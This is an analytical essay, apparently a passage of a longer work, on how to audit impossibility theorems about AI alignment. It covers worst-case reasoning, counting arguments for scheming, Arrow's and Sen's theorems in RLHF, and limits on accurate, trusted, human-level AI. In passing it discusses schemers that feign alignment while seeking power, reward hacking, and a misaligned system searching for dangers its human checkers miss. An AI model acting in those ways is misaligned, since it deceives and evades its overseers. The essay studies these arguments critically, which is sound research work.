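It is easy to make several of these errors at once when applying a hardness proof to a particular trained network. The hard instances in these proofs encode arbitrary formulas or programs, and they become hard only as they grow. Applying the proof therefore assumes that the network resembles those instances and is large enough for the difficulty to matter.

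Arguments that count possibilities have the same form. According to the forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), they start from a space with many more Xs than Ys and conclude that we will probably get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. These arguments make a claim about most members of the space rather than the worst one, but they need the same evidence of typicality.

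The cases differ in how openly the authors state the missing premise. Yao concludes that the set of AI systems that count as safety-critical in the engineer's sense is "necessarily the empty set". Yet Yao also recommends limiting the expressive power of AI systems so that people can still verify them, so the set is empty only if "AI" excludes systems limited in this way. The title of Karpowicz's paper announces a fundamental impossibility, but Karpowicz calls the results "conditional obstructions" and offers the comparison with Gödel's theorems only as a historical analogy. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner includes the premise in the prediction itself, so a reader can see at once what would need checking. Turner predicts that, for most settings of the reward function, trained policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise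 the function they were trained on.

The cases also differ in what the criticism established. Experiments refuted the forecasts that neural networks would fail. Nobody can yet run the corresponding experiment on a superintelligence, so critics of the alignment arguments have mostly shown that the conclusions do not follow. The conclusions could still be true.

### When the strong reading is justified

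A worst case can be a good guide to what will happen, most clearly when something is searching for it. Suppose one plan in a million gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never choose such a plan, but one that compares three million random plans and keeps the highest-scoring one will do so about 95 per cent of the time.

The forum post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* uses this distinction to separate two claims that researchers often conflate. If a misaligned AI system proposes actions and ten people check them for hidden dangers, the system will look for a danger they miss, so even a rare one matters. Gradient descent, by contrast, does not search for dangerous models. If training could produce dangerous models, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". Reward hacking is an intermediate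 case, because training selects for flaws that raise the score but not for harm as such.

The strong reading is also right when someone asks for a guarantee that covers every case. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Likewise, the hardness of verification matters directly to a regulator who wants one procedure that works for every network.

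A proof that a problem is hard on average, or remains hard after random noise is added, removes some of the doubt about whether the hard cases are typical. For example, gradient descent fails to find a typical secret subset of bits, not just a contrived one. But the distribution in the proof must resemble the one found in practice. Soltanalian's noisy networks, for instance, are slightly altered encodings of formulas, not trained networks.

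Finally, someone may have measured the premise. One of the results that Brcic and Yampolskiy list is a theorem about fairness by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. Suppose a lender gives each borrower a score for the chance of default, and the average score in each of two groups equals the share p of that group who default. Suppose also that defaulters have the same average score x in both groups, and that everyone else has the same average score y in both. Then

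px + (1 − p)y = p

in each group. If p differs between the groups, both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, so the scores must predict every default perfectly. The theorem covers every scoring method, so there is no question of typicality. A lender can check from its own records whether default rates differ and whether its scores are perfect. If the rates differ and the scores are imperfect, it has to give up at least one of the conditions.

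### Judging safety by the worst case

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI safety should study the worst case, as cryptography and complexity theory do. For AI safety, the worst case is a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. A method that could control it could also control simpler systems, and Yampolskiy expects that people will eventually have to face it as technology advances, with only one chance to succeed. Because failure could mean extinction, Yampolskiy writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves average cases to future work.

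The point about having one chance is serious. The pessimists about neural networks were wrong partly because other researchers could fail for decades and try again. Problems that people solved after repeated failures are a poor guide to a problem where the first failure might be final.

A method that controls the hardest system would also control easier ones, but a proof that nobody can control the hardest system doesn't show that the easier ones can't be controlled. "Worst case" can also mean either the most dangerous system that people might build or the one that is hardest to check. These are not necessarily the same system, and the programs that defeat a checker in undecidability proofs need not be intelligent at all.

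The remaining dispute is about the standard of safety. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and they ask how much would be enough. They argue that perfect guarantees are unattainable partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. That is equally true of bridges and aeroplanes, so the lack of a perfect guarantee does not show that a machine is too dangerous to build. Yampolskiy could reply that no bridge can kill everyone. This is a good reason to demand a very small risk, but then we need to know how large the risk is, and theorems about perfect safety do not measure it.

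### Analysis beyond the worst case

An opposing research programme tries to explain when problems that are hard in the worst case are easy. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, grants that a good worst-case guarantee is the best kind, since users don't need to know anything about their inputs. But worst-case analysis predicts performance accurately only for methods that perform about equally well on all inputs of a given size.

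Sorting data points into natural groups is NP-hard under almost every standard definition, yet simple programs regularly find sensible groups. One explanation is that the problem is "hard only when it doesn't matter", because the difficult instances have no meaningful groups. Researchers have made this precise by studying data whose best grouping stays the same when the numbers change slightly. If it stays the same under large enough changes, some of these problems can be solved in polynomial time.

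Computer memory is a more exact example. A computer keeps a limited number of pages of data in fast memory, and when it needs a page that is not there, it has to discard another. Whatever fixed rule the computer uses, an adversary can keep requesting the page it has just discarded, so that every request misses. All such rules therefore rank equally in worst-case analysis, although engineers know that discarding the least recently used page works well.

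Real programs tend to return to pages they used recently. In 2005 Susanne Albers and colleagues measured this tendency by the number of different pages that can occur in n consecutive requests. If that number is at most √n, rounded up, and memory holds k pages, their formula gives the least-recently-used rule a miss rate of at most 1/(k + 1) over a long run. With room for 99 pages, at most one request in a hundred misses, and no fixed rule can guarantee a lower rate. Engineers can check from recorded requests whether their programs meet the √n condition, and so test the unstated premise that real inputs are easy, or hard.

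Roughgarden calls the adversarial picture of data "rather paranoid", but makes an exception for security applications. Much of AI safety falls under that exception, because attackers choose prompts and a capable model might look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. Roughgarden (2020) also notes in *Distributional Analysis* that average-case analysis can encourage methods that suit one assumed distribution too closely. For example, a low failure rate on the questions people ask a chatbot today is weak evidence of how often the same model will fail when it runs a company's computers.

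### Possibility theorems

People also read too much into theorems that sound encouraging. The best known is the universal approximation theorem. LibreTexts' *Two caveats* credits early proofs to George Cybenko and to Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, all in 1989. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin above zero, some network with one hidden layer approximates the function to within that margin everywhere in the region. This holds for units with any continuous response except a polynomial.

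*Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* calls the universal approximation theorem "a rather boring result", since any sufficiently well-behaved class of functions, such as polynomials, has the same property. Yet people often cite the theorem as the reason neural networks work. The theorem also leaves open whether training will find the right weights. As Hutter puts it in *Universality of Neural Networks*, "Representation is necessary but not sufficient for learnability". For example, gradient descent cannot find the secret-subset rule, even though a small network can represent it.

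Textbooks usually add that the theorem does not determine how large the network must be. Ismailov shows that 3d + 2 hidden units in two layers are enough to approximate functions of d ≥ 2 variables to any accuracy, if the units have a specially designed activation function.

For functions of one variable, a single unit is enough. The construction lists all polynomials with rational coefficients and places them one after another along the unit's response curve, with the mth polynomial between 2m − 1 and 2m. For any continuous function between 0 and 1, some polynomial on the list comes as close as desired, so the unit can approximate the function by shifting its input to that polynomial's stretch of the curve. If the polynomial is the trillionth on the list, the shift is about two trillion. The network can be this small because its response curve contains approximations to all these functions,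 but the theorem doesn't help training find the right one.

A proof that a system is secure can have a similar gap, because it covers only the attacks its assumptions allow. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, recalls a cartoon in which a defender of a wooden fort asks, "are they allowed to do that?" as attackers shoot burning arrows at it.

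### Treating a gap as proof of safety

Refuting an argument for danger can lead to the opposite mistake. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises the argument that training will probably produce *schemers*, AI systems that pretend to be aligned while planning to gain power. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than well-behaved systems, because a schemer could have almost any goal while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one.

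They reply with a parody of the argument. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Almost all functions that fit those examples give wrong answers elsewhere, so the same reasoning would predict that the network could not generalise. It did generalise. Networks can represent the bad functions too, so an inability to represent them does not explain the result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of these had weights close to those of networks that generalised well.

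The parody shows that counting functions alone is a bad way to predict what training produces. Commenters on the post replied that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so counting settings would correctly predict generalisation. That is a reasonable reply, but anyone who uses it to predict scheming then has to show that schemers' goals correspond to more settings than other goals do.

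Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Removing a reason to expect scheming does not justify such a low figure. They do offer some evidence that scheming is unlikely. For example, they note that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity. But they present their evidence only briefly and leave the details for another post.

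An experiment mentioned in the comments shows how much depends on the details of training. An agent was trained on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this goal. We can't infer from either the error or its correction how likely a much more capable system is to scheme.

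### What the historical record can predict

The historical cases are famous because the pessimistic conclusion failed, so they do not show how often such conclusions fail, or that the pessimists about alignment will also be wrong. An estimate of the failure rate would also have to count the theorems that people interpreted correctly, which leave fewer traces. For example, histories rarely record that programmers sensibly did not try to build a perfect halting checker.

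Physics has a similar record. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes how physicists in the 1960s hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with those that relate different kinds of particle. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under certain assumptions, only a trivial combination was possible, and most of the work stopped. Within a few years, three groups that had not set out to get round the theorem found a non-trivial combination, now called supersymmetry. They used a more general kind of algebra than the theorem had assumed.

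Dardashti concludes that such theorems are, at first, "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes", because a contradiction between a goal and a set of assumptions does not determine which of them to give up. That reasoning is sound for any theorem whose assumptions are open to doubt. Dardashti also notes that one could reach the same conclusion by induction from past theorems that physicists got round. This second argument is much weaker, because those cases are little evidence about the theorems that physicists did not get round.

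Some limits on learning machines have held. A perceptron cannot compute parity unless one of its simple predicates depends on every point. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Learning is still possible because real problems are not spread evenly, but the theorems mean that every successful method relies on some inductive bias.

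Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result bears directly on alignment. They proved that observing behaviour is not enough to separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it, even with a preference for simple explanations. A person who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and watching more games would not show which. An AI system that is meant to learn people's preferences from their behaviour therefore also needs assumptions about how people make mistakes.

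## A procedure for auditing a theorem about alignment

Anyone who meets a new theorem about alignment can look for the five gaps by asking seven questions:

1. *What does each "for all" and "there exists" range over?* The theorem may cover every program or every set of preferences, while the conclusion concerns only a few.
2. *Which assumption stands for the real system, and who has checked it?* This is the bridge premise. Sometimes researchers can measure it, as Kwa and colleagues did with the tails of reward models' errors.
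3. *Would the same proof condemn something that works?* Guerzhoy tested the AI-by-Learning proof in this way by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet.
4. *Does a small change to the criterion or the environment reverse the result?* Thorstad reversed the power-seeking count by adding a harmless closed region.
5. *Is each condition sufficient, necessary or both?*
6. *What do the numbers come to at real sizes?*
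7. *Who or what picks the instance?* It may be chance, a user, an attacker or a training process, or only the author of the proof.

The order matters because the auditor can learn little from a theorem's numbers and conditions before knowing what the theorem covers. The auditor then rewrites the conclusion as the strongest statement the proof supports, and names a measurement or lemma that would support a stronger one.

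### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines the judgements of many people into one reward, and those people often disagree. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on combining rankings. Suppose a rule takes the rankings that two or more people give to three or more options, and returns a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

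- *unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible set of individual rankings;
- *social ordering*: the group ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C;
- *unanimity*: if everyone puts A above B, so does the group;
- *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B;
- *no dictator*: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

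Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback and concludes that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems democratically. But Arrow proved that no rule meets all the conditions, which doesn't settle whether one or several good rules remain after someone drops a condition.

Several voting rules do remain. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules produce the orders CBA, ABC and BCA. It supports Mishra's advice that developers should publish the rule they use.

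Mishra also omits unrestricted domain when listing Arrow's conditions. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn in their survey that some impossibility theorems have "implicit assumptions that limit application", and here an auditor most needs to see the condition that Mishra leaves out.

### Every possible set of rankings

Suppose three people rank three ways for a chatbot to respond to a risky medical question. It can refuse (R), answer with a warning (W) or answer plainly (P). From best to worst, their rankings are RWP, WPR and PRW. Two of the three prefer R to W, two prefer W to P, and two prefer P to R. Majority voting therefore produces a loop, known as a *Condorcet cycle*, instead of a ranking.

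The options also lie on a line from cautious to permissive, with W in the middle. Preferences are *single-peaked* on a line if each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The third person's ranking breaks this pattern because it puts P first but W, the option next to P, last. If that person's ranking is PWR instead, W beats each of the others two votes to one, P beats R by the same margin, and the group ranking is WPR.

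Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when preferences are single-peaked along a line and the number of voters is odd. The median voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because everyone whose favourite is at or to the right of it votes for it, and they are a majority. The same argument works for options to its right. Removing the winner and repeating the argument gives the rest of the ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

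Unrestricted domain is a very strong condition because it requires a voting rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. Three people can rank three options without ties in 6³ = 216 ways, and majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of them. It meets Arrow's remaining conditions on the other 204, but Arrow's theorem still excludes it because of those 12.

Single-peakedness is a strong condition when there are many options. If the options are arranged in a fixed order on a line, four of the six possible rankings of three options are single-peaked, but only 512 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten are.

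### What developers give up

Arrow's theorem applies to committees and elections as much as to AI. If it showed that nobody can align an AI system with a group of people, it would also show that no committee can choose a chair. Committees do choose chairs, using rules that break one of Arrow's conditions.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that the way to avoid dictators and vetoes is to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives. Standard training on human feedback already does this. Developers usually fit a reward r to each answer so that the predicted share of people who prefer answer y to answer z is

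e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)).

According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best fit ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time someone ranks it above another option.

With this choice, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length of output, which is equivalent to a Borda count with three voters. When they added a sixteenth model, Claude 3 Opus fell below GPT-3.5, although neither model had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined. Conitzer and colleagues note that near-duplicate options can also distort a Borda count, and that chatbots may often produce near-duplicate answers.

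Only some small changes to the task avoid Arrow's theorem. Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking does not help, because a similar theorem covers that case. Asking for numerical ratings does help if the numbers mean the same thing for everyone, since a developer can then average them. But raters can manipulate an average. If three people's honest ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6, the first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, although the median would stay at 6.

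Raters who know the rule for combining their rankings may manipulate the result by reporting whatever preferences serve them best, and developers choose which answers the raters compare. An auditor therefore cannot assume that harmful combinations of rankings occur only by chance.

### Whether real feedback has the right structure

If cycles are common in human feedback, a reward represents it poorly. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, some reward orders every pair of answers as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Single-peakedness is sufficient for such a reward to exist, but not necessary. In the chatbot example with a cycle, the best-fitting reward gives R, W and P the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual splits are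 two to one.

Liu and colleagues also prove that when at least three people rank n answers at random, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This holds if all rankings are equally likely, and also if some answers tend to do better than others by a limited amount. They conclude that training on a reward will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

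The bridge premise is that real people's rankings resemble these random ones. Liu and colleagues call the assumption that all rankings are equally likely strong and often unrealistic. Their other model fits a hundred versions of the same advice better than it fits a mixture of good advice and gibberish. They do not give values for the constants, so we cannot tell from the formula whether ten answers are enough to make a cycle likely. With three answers, they estimate that about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings give a cycle.

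The location of a cycle matters too. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle but a majority prefers the fourth to each of them. No reward can reproduce every majority preference here, but a reward can still rank the fourth answer first. They also prove that such an overall winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, so the example does not refute their result, although this proof also assumes random rankings.

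Gordienko and colleagues treated each metric as a voter and tested for structure in data on language models. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent of cases, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

Single-peakedness was less common when the metrics measured different things. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 40 per cent of cases were single-peaked, though majority voting was still consistent in 81 per cent. In OpenML, another collection of data sets, only four of the 80 met any of the sufficient conditions tested, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. A failed test for single-peakedness is therefore poor evidence of a cycle.

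The voters here were metrics, some of them nearly identical, so the results show how to run the test but not what it would find in people. Human raters may agree with each other more than metrics such as speed and accuracy do when one answer is plainly wrong, and less when the question is political. Ordinary feedback data often cannot settle this, because each person compares only two answers and different people see different pairs.

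The list of options is also a modelling choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that developers ultimately choose among settings of a model's many parameters, and these settings are hard to treat as a short list of candidates.

At most, Arrow's theorem shows that a developer who combines rankings of three or more answers must give up at least one of the five conditions. If the feedback is single-peaked, the developer can give up unrestricted domain without any practical drawback. Someone could learn more by asking the same people to rank the same sets of answers and counting how often cycles occur among the best answers.

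### Private preferences

Mishra draws a stronger conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", from a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen considered cases where at least two people each have the final say between some pair of options that concerns only that person. He proved that no method of choosing can work for every possible set of preferences if it must both respect these rights and reject any option when everyone prefers another.

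Mishra's example does not produce this conflict. Output 1 is that a political party is fascist, output 2 is that it is not, and output 3 is neutral. Reviewer A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the final say between 1 and 3, which eliminates output 1. Reviewer B ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the final say between 2 and 3, which eliminates output 3. Output 2 remains, and there is no output that both reviewers prefer to it.

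If B's ranking were 1, 2, 3 instead, both reviewers would prefer output 1 to output 2, so output 2 would also be ruled out and no output would be left. Sen's theorem is correct, but the conflict arises only for some sets of preferences.

The argument also assumes that everyone must receive the same output. A chatbot can answer different users differently, so many private preferences can become settings that each user controls. Mishra similarly recommends aligning models with particular groups. This would not help with a system whose decisions affect everyone at once.

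### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem about what AI systems can say. They presented it at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, or FORC. According to the theorem, a system can have at most two of three properties:

- it is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may reply "don't know";
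- it is *trusted* if some group of people assumes that it is accurate;
- it is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The simplest version of the proof adapts Turing's construction to a system A that always finishes and classifies programs as stopping or not stopping. The program G runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A classifies G as stopping, and otherwise stops.

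An accurate A cannot reply that G stops, because G would then not stop. Since A does not give that reply, G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove that G stops, but A can never correctly give that reply.

As with Turing's theorem, another accurate system could answer the question about G correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan note that developers could train a successor to handle G, but that the successor would have a troublesome program of its own.

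### What the three words mean

"Never makes a false claim" rules out even one mistake about one program. Panigrahy and Sharan show that the problem remains when A may give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25. They construct a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but about which A must always say "don't know". But the relaxed condition must still hold for every program, so a system that is accurate about 999,999 programs in a million does not satisfy it if the remaining answer is off by more than 0.25.

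"Trusted" means that people assume A is accurate, whether or not they have good reason to. They do not need this assumption in the simplest version, because they can run G and watch it stop. They need it in the fuller proof, where A might run forever. The human "solution" is then a proof that assumes A is accurate, so if A is not accurate, the proof does not establish its conclusion.

"Human-level" means being able to match any proof that any human can give. No individual person meets that standard, since nobody can solve every problem that other people can.

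Applying the same argument to a person shows how odd the standard is. Suppose a program displays the question "Will this program stop?" to Alice. It loops forever if she types "yes" and stops if she types anything else. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot type "yes", so a friend who trusts her can prove that the program stops. By this test Alice falls short of human-level reasoning, although she may fully understand the program.

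Alice could still whisper the answer to her friend, and in the simplest version of the proof, A can do something similar. If we add a comment to G's text but still have the new program run A on the original text, the new program behaves exactly as G does. A can correctly report that the new program stops, because that report doesn't affect what the program does. The fuller proof rules this out with a more complicated program that A cannot certify even in a rewritten form. But the difficulty still arises because the program's behavior depends on A's verdict about it, so it is weak evidence that A reasons worse than people do.

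The theorem still holds when time is limited. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it will still be running after T steps. An accurate A must say "don't know" about this program unless A itself runs for almost T steps. At a billion steps a second, running that long takes about a second if T is a billion and 32 years if T is 10¹⁸. How much this matters depends on whether anyone needs an answer about such a program.

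Whoever writes the proof picks the program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They suggest that general-purpose systems might encounter programs that call them in practice. This is plausible because AI agents often run other AI models, but such a program causes this problem only if it also does the opposite of what the system predicts.

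The theorem extends to checking for harm if the checker always finishes and does no harm itself. The corresponding program runs the checker on its own code and does harm only if the checker classifies it as harmless. Approving the program would therefore be a mistake, and a checker that avoids this mistake must reject a program that then does no harm. Few people would object to that rejection, because the program would have done harm if approved.

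### A system that sometimes errs

The names of the properties affect how the theorem sounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), called an accurate system "safe" and a human-level one "AGI". The central argument was the same, but the abstract stated that "a safe and trusted AI system cannot be an AGI system". This applies to ordinary safety only if one harmless mistake about a program makes a system unsafe. The newer labels need a weaker bridge premise. Both versions state that the result allows more relaxed definitions that could still be useful.

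Turing's result holds only in a weaker form for systems that sometimes err. A system that always finishes will either wrongly report that its program G stops or fail to report that G stops when it does. This does not set a minimum for how often the system errs or answers "don't know" on the programs people give it. A system that is wrong about one program in a million could still be more accurate than any person. People could reasonably rely on it to that degree, but they could no longer assume in a proof that it is always right.

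A stronger conclusion would need a lemma showing that useful tasks contain many such problems even when no program reacts to the system's verdict. Researchers could instead measure how often programs submitted to a real checker consult its verdict and then do the opposite.

### What an audit cannot settle

An audit cannot show that a conclusion is false, because the conclusion may be true for reasons other than the theorem. Perhaps nobody will ever build an accurate, trusted and human-level system, for instance because training data always contain errors.

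An auditor can also be too strict. No theorem describes a real system exactly, so a difference between the two matters only if it could change the conclusion.

Even careful auditors may disagree about a bridge premise. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) sets Arrow's theorem aside because its constraints "may not apply to AI systems", and relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. The simplest one shows that four plausible conditions cannot all hold. The argument starts with a population of very happy people.

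1. Making all of them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the added people.
3. Raising everyone's welfare a little is better still.
4. But the original population is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living, including this last one.

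The first three conditions make the last population better than the original, which contradicts the fourth. Eckersley argues that learning values from human feedback does not avoid the problem if it produces a complete ranking of outcomes, and proposes making AI systems uncertain about which outcome is better. In a cycle of n conditions, at least one must then have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is 1/4 here.

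One auditor might object that a system for allocating doctors' time never has to compare such populations. Eckersley replies that medical systems already make trade-offs between length of life, quality of life and fertility, and that even small decisions can violate the conditions. Another might accept that the theorem is relevant but reject the fourth condition, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does in arguing that enough lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. These disputes are about which comparisons a system has to make and which values it should have, so rechecking the proof would not resolve them.
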